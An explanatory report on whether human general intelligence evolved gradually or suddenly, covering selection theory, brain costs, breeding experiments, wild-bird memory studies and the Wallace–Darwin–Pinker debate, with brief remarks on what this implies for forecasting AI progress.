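# Did general intelligence evolve gradually or suddenly? Natural selection, the human case and what it implies for AI

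## What has to be explained, and what "gradual" and "sudden" mean

Humans are great apes whose closest living relatives are chimpanzees and bonobos. The three species share an ancestor that lived some six to eight million years ago. Humans now farm, write, do mathematics and fly spacecraft, while chimpanzees and bonobos use a small set of tools such as sticks and stones. Researchers have long disagreed about whether the abilities behind science and technology built up a little at a time over millions of years or mostly came late and fast.

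Humans have general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones absent from the environment in which their ancestors evolved. This is puzzling because natural selection has no foresight, so it could not have favored an ancestor because a remote descendant would understand calculus.

Some people who forecast artificial intelligence see the human case as a precedent for a sudden jump in what machines can do, because a modest change to an ape's brain seems to have had enormous effects. Others see steady improvement in the same history. The answer affects how much warning we should expect before AI transforms the world.

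### How selection works, and why it cannot plan

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* discusses. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (heredity), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (selection). When all three conditions hold, the more fertile variants usually become more common. But if each of two variants does best when it is rare, the population can settle at a stable mixture of the two.

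New variants come from mutations, which are copying errors in DNA, and from the reshuffling of existing variants in sexual reproduction. Mutations arise regardless of what the organism needs, and most do nothing or do harm. *Understanding Natural Selection* (Gregory, 2009) therefore describes adaptation as a two-step process in which undirected errors produce variants and differences in reproduction then determine which ones spread.

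Natural selection favours traits that raise fitness, the expected contribution of offspring to later generations. Survival matters only as far as it affects that contribution. A trait that shortens life can spread if it raises reproduction enough, and a cleverer ape that outlived its neighbours but left no more descendants would have had no advantage in fitness.

A small advantage is enough to spread a variant through a population. Suppose carriers of a variant leave on average 1 per cent more offspring than non-carriers. If we ignore chance and the complications of sexual inheritance, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, and the variant goes from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 920 generations. For an ape that is roughly 20,000 years, a very short time in the fossil record.

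But chance also matters. Some individuals leave many offspring through luck, and biologists call the resulting random change in the frequency of variants genetic drift. The philosopher Roberta Millstein describes selection as discriminate sampling. The parents of the next generation are a sample of the present one, and selection occurs when a trait affects which individuals are sampled, while drift occurs when the sampling doesn't depend on their traits. A useful new mutation starts out in a single individual, so drift often removes it before selection can make it common.

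Selection makes a variant more common only when its carriers leave more offspring now than carriers of the alternatives, so it can't favour a variant for what it might make possible later. A mutation that made its bearers slightly worse at finding food would become rarer under selection, even if it would permit algebra when combined with forty later mutations. Every step towards science had to help its carriers reproduce at the time, come along with something that did, or spread by chance. Gregory adds, though, that a trait can exist long before the conditions that make it useful.

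### Humans and chimpanzees compared

Geneticists date the split by counting the differences between genomes and dividing by the rate at which differences accumulate. Their estimates vary more than textbooks suggest. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly complete genomes for six ape species and puts the split at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. *Parting ways* (d'Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues, 2026) collects 202 published estimates, which range from 1.3 to 14 million years. Pooling only the genome-based estimates gives 8.0 million years, with a range of 7.3 to 8.7 million.

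Genetic dates for the split are uncertain because they depend on the mutation rate. Researchers can measure that rate directly by comparing parents with their children, but *Human Germline Mutation and the Erratic Evolutionary Clock* shows that the measured rate puts the human–chimpanzee divergence at 12 million years ago and the divergence from the monkeys of Africa and Asia at an implausibly old 62 million. The rate must have changed. Fossils provide a separate check. Williams, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Earliest evidence of hominin bipedalism in Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, argue from the twist of a thighbone and a small bump where a hip ligament attaches that an ape-like creature of about seven million years ago already walked upright. If it did, and if it was a hominin (a member of the human lineage after the split), the younger genetic dates are too young. Other specialists dispute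 both that it walked upright and that it was a hominin. This report uses seven million years as a round figure for the split, since an error of a quarter in either direction changes little in what follows.

Upright walking, incidentally, is the earliest known mark of the human line. Brain growth came later.

Human and chimpanzee DNA differ by about 1.2 per cent on average at sites where mutations probably have no effect. That figure covers only the stretches of DNA that can be aligned. Yoo and colleagues found that between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome does not align one-to-one with that of another ape species, partly because repetitive DNA evolves fast and partly because software has trouble aligning it. We can infer little from either figure about how human and chimpanzee minds differ.

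The human brain is three to four times as large as the chimpanzee's; *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* gives a round figure of three for great apes in general. The ratio of neurons is similar, with about 86 billion in a human and an estimated 28 billion in a chimpanzee, according to *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* In the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that is heavily involved in planning and language, the ratio is only about two. Humans have about 16 billion neurons there, though the counts reviewed in *The uniqueness of the human brain* vary a good deal, and *The elephant brain in numbers* puts the chimpanzee at 8 billion. The human cortex is also about as big as one would predict for a primate with so large a brain, and its basic plan is an ordinary primate one.

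Behavioural tests suggest an even less dramatic difference, at least for small children. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same battery of tasks to children aged two and a half, chimpanzees and orangutans. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about the physical world and far better on problems about other minds and social learning. It would be rash to conclude that human physical reasoning starts out at the chimpanzee's level. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) ran the same tasks with 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable to the apes'. Either monkeys and apes are closer than most people assume, or the battery misses differences that matter. Toddlers also have most of their learning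 ahead of them.

Humans and chimpanzees differ far more in their effects on the world than in any of the brain measurements. There are more than eight billion humans, on every continent, and at most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees, whose survival now depends largely on what humans decide.

### What "general" means

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean something else, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman proposed a single underlying factor, *g*, to explain this. It accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in human performance. Studies of other animals have reported similar factors that account for 30 to 60 per cent. However, *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, warns that the estimates depend on which tasks are included,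 and that several tasks may simply rely on the same learning mechanism.

Whatever *g* turns out to be, it describes how individuals in a population differ. It does not measure how broad any one individual's abilities are, as *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes explicit. A population of identical geniuses would show no *g*, because everyone would score the same. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, called general intelligence a major evolutionary puzzle and drew on such statistics. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) replied in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that it is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". That objection has force against *g*, but not against the fact that humans learn things no ancestor ever did.

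Whether human intelligence is general at all is a separate dispute. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly replied that he was plainly wrong (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, 2025). LeCun and his co-authors then made the case at length. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that evolution tuned humans to the tasks that mattered for survival and that people can't see their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but ordinary software beats him easily, so the paper considers him good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess.

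Hassabis answers by distinguishing general intelligence from universal intelligence. He grants that no finite system can be good at everything, but says a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also finds it remarkable that brains "evolved for hunter gathering" invented chess. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

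They are surely right that humans can solve only a sliver of all computable problems. But that is the wrong comparison for a question about evolution, which should compare humans with other apes and with what ancestral life required. By that standard, chess supports Hassabis's view, because ancestral life did not require it, humans learn it in an afternoon, and chimpanzees do not learn it. Generality in this sense comes in degrees, and a species can have it while being very bad at some tasks, such as echolocation.

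### One history, four curves

Whether a change is gradual or sudden depends on what is measured and over what timescale. In this report, a change is gradual if the measure stays close to its earlier trend on that timescale, and sudden if it rises far above that trend.

At least four quantities separate humans from the common ancestor: the genetic changes on the human branch, the cognitive ability of an individual, the knowledge people have accumulated, and their power over the environment. They need not move together. The timeline below uses round dates, a split seven million years ago and generations of 20 years. *GC-biased gene conversion in X-chromosome palindromes* uses the same assumptions to get 350,000 generations on each branch. (Human generations are nearer 25 or 30 years, which would bring the total below 300,000.)

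| Event on the human line | Years ago | Generations ago | Share of the time since the split already past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split from the chimpanzee line | 7,000,000 | 350,000 | 0% |
| Stone tools in use | 3,000,000 | 150,000 | 57% |
| Early *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 15,000 | 96% |
| First farming | 12,000 | 600 | 99.8% |
| First writing | 5,000 | 250 | 99.93% |
| Modern science | 400 | 20 | 99.99% |

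If mutations accumulate at a roughly steady rate, about 99.8 per cent of the genetic change on the human branch happened before farming began. If anything, the human line has changed slowly. Long generations reduce the number of mutations per year, and Yoo and colleagues found about a fifth as many inversions (stretches of chromosome that have flipped round) as they expected for a branch of its length. Total genetic change per year therefore shows no burst. But most of that change has little to do with the brain, so a steady total could hide a cluster of changes in the few genes that mattered.

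Human power over the environment, by contrast, grew abruptly when measured in years. Only a few million people were alive when farming began, so more than 99.9 per cent of the growth in human numbers since the split falls in the last 0.2 per cent of the time. Growth in energy use would be even more concentrated in that period. Accumulated knowledge is harder to measure, but most of what fills a library dates from after the invention of writing.

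Individual ability is harder to trace, because skulls and tools are only indirect evidence of it and their interpretation is contested. But it seems fairly safe to infer that the capacity to learn reading and arithmetic is old. By one genetic estimate, the ancestors of African and non-African peoples separated more than 100,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed, yet children from every population learn to read and do arithmetic. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestors could have learned these things too. If so, the capacity existed for tens of thousands of years while human power over the world hardly grew, and the later rapid growth in power is poor evidence that individual ability grew rapidly at the same time.

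Whether a change counts as gradual or sudden can depend on the timescale, even when the quantity measured is the same. Spread over 350,000 generations, the threefold difference in brain size requires average growth of about 0.0003 per cent per generation, far too little for anyone to notice between parent and child. Even if all of it happened within the last two million years, the average would be only 0.001 per cent. But life on Earth is nearly four billion years old, and the entire human branch takes up about 0.2 per cent of that, so on a chart of the whole history of life the tripling looks sudden, a vertical line at the right-hand edge.

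The best measure of time depends on the question. Selection acts through reproduction, so generations are the right unit for asking whether it had enough opportunity to produce a human brain. Years can mislead here, because a bacterium that divides every half hour goes through 350,000 generations in twenty years. The share of evolutionary time is the right measure for asking whether an observer who had watched life for billions of years would have predicted humans. Knowledge passes from one person to another many times within a single generation, so calendar years make more sense for it than either of the other measures.

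## When selection favours more cognition: benefits and costs at the margin

There have been at least as many generations on the chimpanzee branch as on the human one, yet chimpanzee brains probably changed much less. Better thinking would surely have been of some use to chimpanzees. But a larger brain also has drawbacks, so we can't tell from its usefulness alone whether selection will favour it.

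### The marginal rule

Suppose an ape whose brain is one gram heavier than average finds a little more food, which by itself would let it leave 0.3 per cent more offspring. The extra gram also burns energy that could have gone into milk or muscle, which reduces its offspring by 0.2 per cent. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the marginal fitness return, the net change in fitness from a small increase in a trait. Since it is positive, genes for slightly larger brains become more common and the average brain size rises. At the new average, the next gram probably brings in less food than the last one did, because the easiest gains come first. The average stops rising when one more gram would add as much fitness as it takes away, and it falls if the return is negative.

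The rule applies to the next gram of brain tissue, not to the whole brain. An ape would die without a brain, so the total benefit of having one is enormous at any size, but we can't infer from this whether selection would favour a slightly larger one.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013), applies the same reasoning to the whole body. Cells in every organ run on the same fuel, so any organ can use the available energy. If an extra unit of energy added more to fitness in the immune system than in the brain, selection would favour animals that shifted energy from the brain to the immune system, until an extra unit added about as much in either place. Selection therefore favours spending more energy on the brain only when that adds more to fitness than other uses would, such as a better gut or a heavier infant.

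### How fast a trait moves

The marginal rule gives the direction of change. For the speed, biologists use the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the average of the trait among parents, counting each parent once for every offspring it leaves, minus the average in the whole population before selection. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences whose effects simply add up, so that offspring reliably resemble their parents. It lies between 0 and 1, and the "squared" is left over from older notation. R, the response, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next.

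For example, if the average brain in a population is 400 cubic centimetres and the average among parents is 402, then S is 2. With a heritability of 0.5, the next generation averages 401. If all the variation came from childhood diet, the heritability would be zero and the next generation would average 400 again, however many offspring the large-brained parents had. Vámos, McCallum and Shaw (2025) note in *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird* that far fewer studies have measured the heritability of cognitive traits in wild animals than have linked such traits to fitness, and that the results are mixed.

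We can also use the equation to calculate the strength of selection from the rate of growth. The human brain would triple in two million years if it grew by 0.001 per cent per generation. With a heritability of 0.5, that growth needs an average selection differential of only 0.002 per cent, which for a brain of 600 cubic centimetres is less than the volume of a grain of rice. No field study could detect selection that weak. Selection was probably stronger than this in some periods and absent or reversed in others, but the average doesn't show this variation.

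### More than survival

Intelligence can evolve because it helps animals mate, care for offspring or help relatives, as well as because it helps them survive. The New York Times (2014) described an experiment in which Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki of the University of Lausanne forced fruit flies into monogamy. Male flies normally chase off rivals and seek out females on rotting fruit. Without that competition, the flies became worse at learning within a few dozen generations. Monogamy does not obviously change what a fly has to learn to stay alive, so competition for mates had apparently been maintaining the flies' ability to learn.

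Selection can favour helping relatives because relatives share genes. If an ape carries a rare gene, each full sibling has a one-half probability of carrying a copy too, so a gene that makes the ape give up one offspring can spread if its full siblings gain more than two. An old female who remembers where to find water in a drought can still help spread her genes after her last birth by leading relatives there.

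The word "only" is wrong too. Drift can carry a slightly harmful variant to high frequency, especially in a small population. A trait can also move because it shares genes or a path of development with another trait that selection favours. The breeder's equation has a version for this. With two traits, the response of the first is

R₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

where each β measures how steeply fitness rises with one trait while the other stays fixed, G₁₁ is the heritable variance of the first trait, and G₁₂ measures how far the two traits vary together for genetic reasons. Let the first trait be brain size and suppose it is mildly harmful, with β₁ = −0.1, while selection favours the second trait at β₂ = 0.4. If G₁₁ is 1 and G₁₂ is 0.5, the response is −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, and the brain grows although its direct effect on fitness is negative.

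González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, use a model to argue that the human brain expanded as a by-product of selection on fertility. In the model, females divide their energy among the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain acquires skills that bring in energy, but fitness depends directly only on how many ripe egg follicles a female has at each age. The model reproduces many features of how brain and body size developed and evolved in six hominin species.

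This is more consistent with the marginal rule than it sounds. In the model, the brain affects fitness only indirectly, because better skills help to feed the tissue that produces eggs. Whether we call the brain a by-product depends partly on whether we count this indirect effect. The model also fixes the risk of death at every age, which rules out any survival benefit from being cleverer.

### A worked model: small steps, large response

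Let b be brain size, and let its benefit to fitness be a√b, where a is how much the animal's way of life rewards cognition. The benefit always rises with b, but more and more slowly, so a brain four times as large brings only twice the benefit. Let the cost be cb, where c is the cost per unit of brain. A linear cost is realistic, at least for energy. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* reports that a brain's total energy use is proportional to its number of neurons and so, in primates, to its volume.

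Net fitness is then

W = a√b − cb

A small increase in b adds benefit at the rate a/(2√b) and cost at the rate c. The two are equal when √b = a/2c, so the best brain size is

b* = (a/2c)²

With a = 2 and c = 1, the best size is 1. Doubling the payoff to a = 4 raises the best size to 4, and so does halving the cost to c = 0.5. A 73 per cent rise in the payoff is enough to triple the best size.

This change can happen gradually. If the payoff rises by 1 per cent, the best brain size rises by about 2 per cent, and selection moves the population to that size. If the payoff keeps rising by 1 per cent every thousand generations, it doubles and the best brain size quadruples in about 70,000 generations, or 1.4 million years for an ape.

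The square root is a convenient choice, but the size of the response depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. If the benefit is a·bᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, doubling the payoff multiplies the best size by 2 raised to the power 1/(1 − k). That is a factor of 2.5 when k is a quarter, 4 when it is a half and 16 when it is three quarters. Nobody has measured how quickly returns diminished for an ancestral ape. If benefits accelerate before they level off, a fitness valley can separate the current size from the best one.

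Yudkowsky asks whether the brain should shrink or grow if a mutation lets an animal do the same thinking with 19 per cent of its energy instead of 20. He compares this to buying more efficient light bulbs. If your rooms are already as bright as you like, your bill goes down. If light used to be too expensive to use freely, you may add so much that your bill goes up, which economists call the Jevons paradox. In the square-root model the brain grows, and a mutation that doubled the work done by each gram would double the best size. If the benefit rose only with the logarithm of the work done, the best size would stay the same, and if it flattened out faster than that, the brain would shrink. So a lineage whose brains got smaller did not necessarily become less intelligent.

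### What a brain costs

Most mammals spend 3 to 4 per cent of their resting energy on the brain, and monkeys and apes spend about 8 per cent. Adult humans spend 20 to 25 per cent, though the brain makes up only 2 per cent of the body, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. The share is far higher in children, at about 87 per cent at birth and 44 per cent at age five. Estimates for childhood differ (*From fossils to mind* puts the share above 60 per cent at the age when connections between neurons form fastest), but on any of them the brain uses a large part of a small child's energy. Humans' total resting metabolism isn't raised to match, so some other organ must get a smaller share.

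In the model, though, c measures lost offspring, not calories. A brain that uses a lot of energy may hardly reduce an animal's number of offspring when food is plentiful, but the same brain could be ruinous in a famine. A change of diet can therefore lower c without any change in the brain.

Large brains also take a long time to grow. A human newborn's brain is only 28 per cent as large as its mother's, against an average of 43 per cent in other primates (*Take it to the limit*), and someone has to carry and feed the helpless infant while its brain develops. A longer childhood also means that more of the young die before they can breed. If 2 per cent die each year, five extra years of childhood reduce the number who live to reproduce by nearly 10 per cent.

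Another disadvantage is difficult birth, which textbooks have long treated as unique to humans. *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* (Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) compares the size of the newborn's head with the mother's pelvic opening across a wide range of primates, using three-dimensional measurements suited to each species. Humans have the tightest fit of any living ape, but squirrel monkeys and bushbabies have a tighter one. In one captive colony of squirrel monkeys, 16 per cent of infants were stillborn. *Humans are not unique* makes the same point for placental mammals in general.

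Difficult birth is still a disadvantage for humans. Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023) defended the idea of a trade-off in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, and Betti also co-wrote the 2026 comparison. But if tiny monkeys give birth despite a worse fit, a tight birth canal probably didn't keep other apes from evolving larger brains.

### Breeding animals for brains and learning

A breeding experiment can come close to measuring the disadvantages of a slightly larger brain, which fossils can't show. The experimenter changes brain size and then looks at what else has changed.

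Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred guppies, which are small tropical fish, for large or small brains relative to body length (*Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*). They started with three stocks of 75 pairs and bred one large-brained and one small-brained line from each. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so they let each pair breed before weighing the parents' brains, then kept the offspring of the most extreme pairs. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation the lines differed by 15.4 per cent in relative brain size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons. If both lines changed equally, each changed by about 1.4 per cent in relative brain size per generation, over a thousand times the average rate for hominins. That pace could not have lasted long, because the experiment drew on existing genetic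 variation and would eventually have needed new mutations. But guppies clearly had enough genetic variation to evolve larger brains quickly, and they hadn't done so in the wild.

Females from the large-brained lines of fish did better in a test of learning about numbers and survived better in enclosures with predators. But these lines also had smaller guts, grew more slowly when young and produced fewer offspring. Whether the benefits of a large brain outweigh these drawbacks presumably depends on how many predators there are.

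How much cleverer the fish became is disputed. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the number test showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that it did. In a later test on 96 females, in which the rewarded choice kept switching, brain size did not predict how the fish learned. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello said she would like to see the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice before anyone extended its conclusions beyond guppies. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* reports some evidence that genes for larger brains tend to go with more developed sexual traits in males, so female preference for showy males could enlarge brains even if females did not choose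 mates for intelligence.

Experiments on fruit flies can run longer and can select for learning itself. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, let flies discover that one of two flavours of food contained bitter quinine, then offered both flavours without it. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had never been bitter. After 51 generations the flies were better learners. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, then found that larvae from the improved lines were worse at competing with others. Larvae bear this cost for having the ability, even if they never use it. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, looked for a separate cost of using the ability by comparing flies that repeatedly had to learn with flies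 of the same stock that did not.

Selection for other traits can also reduce learning ability. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning ability and longevity* that flies bred for long life were almost 40 per cent worse at learning when young, while flies bred for learning lived shorter lives. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that fly populations became worse learners as they adapted over generations to poor food, although nobody had selected against learning.

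Not every experiment finds such a clear disadvantage to better learning. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly, which lived as long as ordinary wasps, carried as much fat and laid as many eggs. But when the experimenters stopped selecting for fast learning, the wasps' learning gradually returned to its original level. Fast learning apparently had some small disadvantage that the measurements missed.

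### Memory and survival in wild birds

Laboratory animals live without predators or winters, so the benefits and drawbacks of better cognition may differ from those in nature. The best field evidence comes from mountain chickadees in California's Sierra Nevada, small birds that hide tens of thousands of seeds in autumn and depend on finding them again in winter. A team from the University of Nevada, Reno, fits the birds with electronic tags and hangs up frames of eight feeders, only one of which will open for a given bird. The team counts how many wrong feeders each bird tries before the right one. Every bird gets its seed in the end, so those with poor memories do not go without food during the test.

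In the first results, young birds that survived their first winter had made fewer errors than those that died. Adults also did better than first-year birds, but individuals did not improve with age, which suggests that the forgetful birds had died (*Natural selection and spatial memory link shown in mountain chickadee research*). *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees* (Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2024) followed 227 birds over their whole lives. In its statistical model, birds with the best spatial memory lived 3.1 years on average and those with the worst lived 1.2. The link remained after excluding birds that died in their first winter. A pair lays about seven eggs a year, so two extra years could mean fourteen more eggs, although most would never become breeding adults.

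These are correlations, and good health might explain both better memory and longer life. A second test makes that explanation less likely. The researchers switched each bird's feeder and measured how quickly it unlearned the old one, a common test of mental flexibility. Performance had no significant link with lifespan, though good health should have helped there too. This may be the most interesting result for general intelligence, because chickadees benefit from remembering places but seem to gain nothing more from being flexible.

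*The quick are the dead* found that less flexible pheasants, those that were slow to reverse a learned association, survived longer after release into the wild. The study did not measure how much energy fast learning used, so the reason is unclear. In other species, broad cognitive ability is sometimes an advantage. Grey mouse lemurs that did well on several cognitive tests lived longer, and female Australian magpies that scored well across a range of tasks had more reproductive success.

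Survival is still only a proxy for fitness. Healy (2025) concludes in *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition* that a decade or more of tests in the wild has found no clear and compelling evidence that better cognition leads to more offspring, partly because body size and condition matter so much more. That conclusion may be a little too strong. Thornton and Boogert, in *Animal Cognition*, describe a study of New Zealand robins in which males with better spatial memory raised more fledglings per clutch, but females showed no such link. Genetic tests on the chickadees also show that males with better memory father more chicks in other males' nests. These results are also correlations, and again concern spatial memory.

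### Why most lineages stay where they are

Not all chickadees have superb memories, and this may be partly because the benefit of a good memory varies from place to place. Memory matters more at high elevations, where winters are harsh. Thornton and Boogert report the suggestion that interbreeding with birds from lower elevations keeps the population mixed. That is uncertain, because the Nevada team has tagged several thousand birds and never seen one move permanently between its high and low sites.

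Populations tend to sit near the point where benefits and costs cancel at the margin, and fitness is nearly flat there. In the square-root model, a brain 10 per cent larger or smaller than the best size loses only about a quarter of a per cent of the net benefit, so quite different brains can do almost equally well and drift can have some effect. When a population is further from that point, selection tends to bring it back, as it did with the wasps. A lack of genetic variation is a poor explanation for why animals don't change, at least for modest changes, since the guppies, flies and wasps all responded when experimenters changed which traits were favoured.

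A temporary advantage therefore isn't enough for a lineage to evolve much greater cognition. The benefits of cognition have to keep rising, or its drawbacks have to keep shrinking, for a very long time, and the gains have to last through bad years when a smaller brain would be safer. Not all of our close relatives evolved large brains. *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*, two late members of our genus, had less than half the brain mass of modern humans.

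## How selection for ancestral tasks could yield abilities nobody needed

Proving theorems never helped our ancestors leave more offspring. If brains grow only when each addition increases reproductive success, it is hard to see how humans came to have brains that can do mathematics. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, concluded that the theory could not explain this ability. He first raised the problem in a few sentences at the end of an 1869 article and made the full argument in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870).

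### Wallace's argument

Wallace started from a principle that Darwin also accepted. Selection makes an organism only slightly better than its rivals, so it can't produce an organ that is useless or harmful when it first appears, or one far more developed than the organism needs. He argued that brain size is one of the best measures of mental power, perhaps the best. He wrote that adults with very small skulls had severe intellectual disabilities, while men such as Napoleon had unusually large heads.

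By that measure, hunter-gatherers had nearly as much mental power as European scholars. Wallace put the average brain sizes of great apes, "savages" and "civilized man" in the ratio 10 to 26 to 32, and the few prehistoric skulls then known were not much smaller than modern ones. Yet he thought hunter-gatherers used very little of this power. They had no need of geometry or philosophy, and in his opinion their hunting took no more ingenuity than that of wolves or jaguars, so a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough. He concluded that selection could not have produced their brain, "an instrument beyond the needs of its possessor". Since the surplus later proved essential to civilisation, he inferred that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution for its own purpose, much as a farmer breeds cattle.

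Wallace's argument rests partly on the racism of its time. He ranked peoples by the average volume of skulls in two collections, though he admitted that some averages came from few specimens, and he wrote of "lower races". He treated living foragers as a guide to an earlier stage of humanity and claimed that their languages had no words for abstract ideas. None of this is sound. Foragers alive in 1870 had as long an evolutionary history as Wallace did. He correctly believed that they had all the faculties of a philosopher in undeveloped form, but he misjudged how much thinking a forager's life requires.

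Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, which makes the problem harder than Wallace realised. If foragers had needed only a gorilla's brain, selection should have made their brains smaller. So anyone answering Wallace has to show what the large brain did for foragers, and then explain why a brain that did those things can also do mathematics.

### Replies from Wright and Darwin

The American philosopher Chauncey Wright reviewed Wallace's book in October 1870. In *Limits of Natural Selection*, he accepted that a forager could learn far more than his life demanded, but denied that this meant he had more brain than he needed. Everything the forager could do beyond his needs might be "only incidental to the powers which are directly serviceable". Wright pointed out that many animals feed by suction, the principle behind a pump, but nobody thinks nature gave them suction in preparation for pumps. Wallace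 himself had reported that some birds with little song of their own learn from other species in captivity and become much better singers. Wallace's reasoning would imply that someone had prepared these birds' voices in advance for captivity.

Wright also proposed that the useful power was language. To use a word, a speaker has to turn attention back from an idea to its sign, against the natural order in which one thing calls up another. Wright suspected that even a little of this takes more brain power than great skill at anything else. If so, most of the difference between an ape's brain and a forager's supports language, which foragers use all day, and philosophy is a small further step. Wright had no measurements to support this and said nobody could get them. But Wallace's argument required the opposite assumption, that abstract reasoning is a separate faculty with its own origin, and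 he had no measurements either. Perhaps Wright's best point is that a forager could learn mathematics with only an education and no further evolution.

Darwin focused on what foragers do. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he observed that people with the simplest technology had already spread more widely than any other highly organised animal. They had invented weapons, traps and canoes, and had learned to make fire, which they could use to make poisonous roots safe to eat. He credited these inventions to observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason. He wrote that he could not understand how Wallace thought a brain slightly better than an ape's would have been enough.

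### The cognitive niche

In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker developed both replies into a single theory. He took the term from John Tooby and Irven DeVore, who started from the fact that almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which benefits from not being eaten. Prey evolve speed or armour and plants evolve poisons, while the animals that eat them evolve ways round these defences. Each side normally needs many generations to adapt to the other. But a hunter who understands cause and effect can invent a trap in an afternoon, and the prey can respond only at the pace of evolution.

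One of Pinker's examples is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, described by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. Armadillos live in burrows that lie several feet down and can run for many yards. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at the entrance. There they burn crusty material from old termite nests, which gives off heavy smoke. They find the other entrances by watching where smoke rises, and block them with dirt. Then they put their ears to the ground and dig where they hear movement. On one occasion, after the hunters had dug several holes without success, a man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. He broke off the vine at the entrance and laid it along the ground to measure the distance. The party then dug straight down to the armadillo.

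This hunt seems very different from what wolves do. It required knowledge of insects and fuels, some physics and geometry, and a lot of talking. It also took years to learn. Among the hunter-gatherers Hillard Kaplan studied, men ate more than they produced until they were 18, and their output peaked at 32, well after they had stopped growing.

Pinker argues that know-how, language and cooperation with non-relatives each made the others more valuable. If I teach you to fish, I still know how, so I lose little by sharing knowledge, which makes it a good thing to trade for favours. Such trade benefits people who can talk and keep track of who owes what. He expects all three to have grown gradually together in any ape that already had free hands, ate a varied diet with some meat, and lived in groups.

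The theory answers Wallace's claim about foragers' needs, but it is less able to explain why the brain tripled in size only in the human lineage. Pinker concedes that this question may be impossible to answer precisely, since there is only one species to study. Stories about living hunters can't settle it either, because they all have modern brains and there are no smaller-brained hunters to compare them with. The Yanomamö also learned much of their armadillo-hunting method from earlier generations, so some researchers credit accumulated culture more than individual reasoning.

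### From hunting to mathematics

Even if better foraging made up for the energy the brain uses, we still need to explain why a brain that evolved for tracking and negotiating can do algebra. In 1982 the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed the word exaptation for a feature that helps its owner in a role it was not selected for. Feathers, their best-known example, probably kept animals warm before any of them flew. Some exaptations began with no function. The loose joints between the skull bones of a human baby let its head squeeze through the birth canal, but young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have such joints too, which suggests that the joints did not evolve to ease birth.

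An ability that arises as a by-product of something selection favoured becomes an exaptation only when it starts to raise fitness. Arithmetic may have done so for traders who fed more children because they could keep accounts, but number theory probably never has.

Pinker argues that people extend old abilities to new subjects through what linguists call metaphorical abstraction. We say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, and also that an inheritance went to Fred, a light went from green to red, and a meeting went from three to four. The first sentence is about movement, while in the others we treat ownership, colour and time as if they were places. This works because the same logic applies. A ball that moves from X to Y is now at Y and no longer at X, just as a ball that Michael gives to Lisa is now hers and no longer his. We also extend reasoning about force to other kinds of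 cause. If Rose had not pushed the door, it would have stayed shut, and if she had not threatened Sadie, Sadie would have stayed. The ideas of a variable and of something that changes its value are most of what a scientist needs to state a hypothesis.

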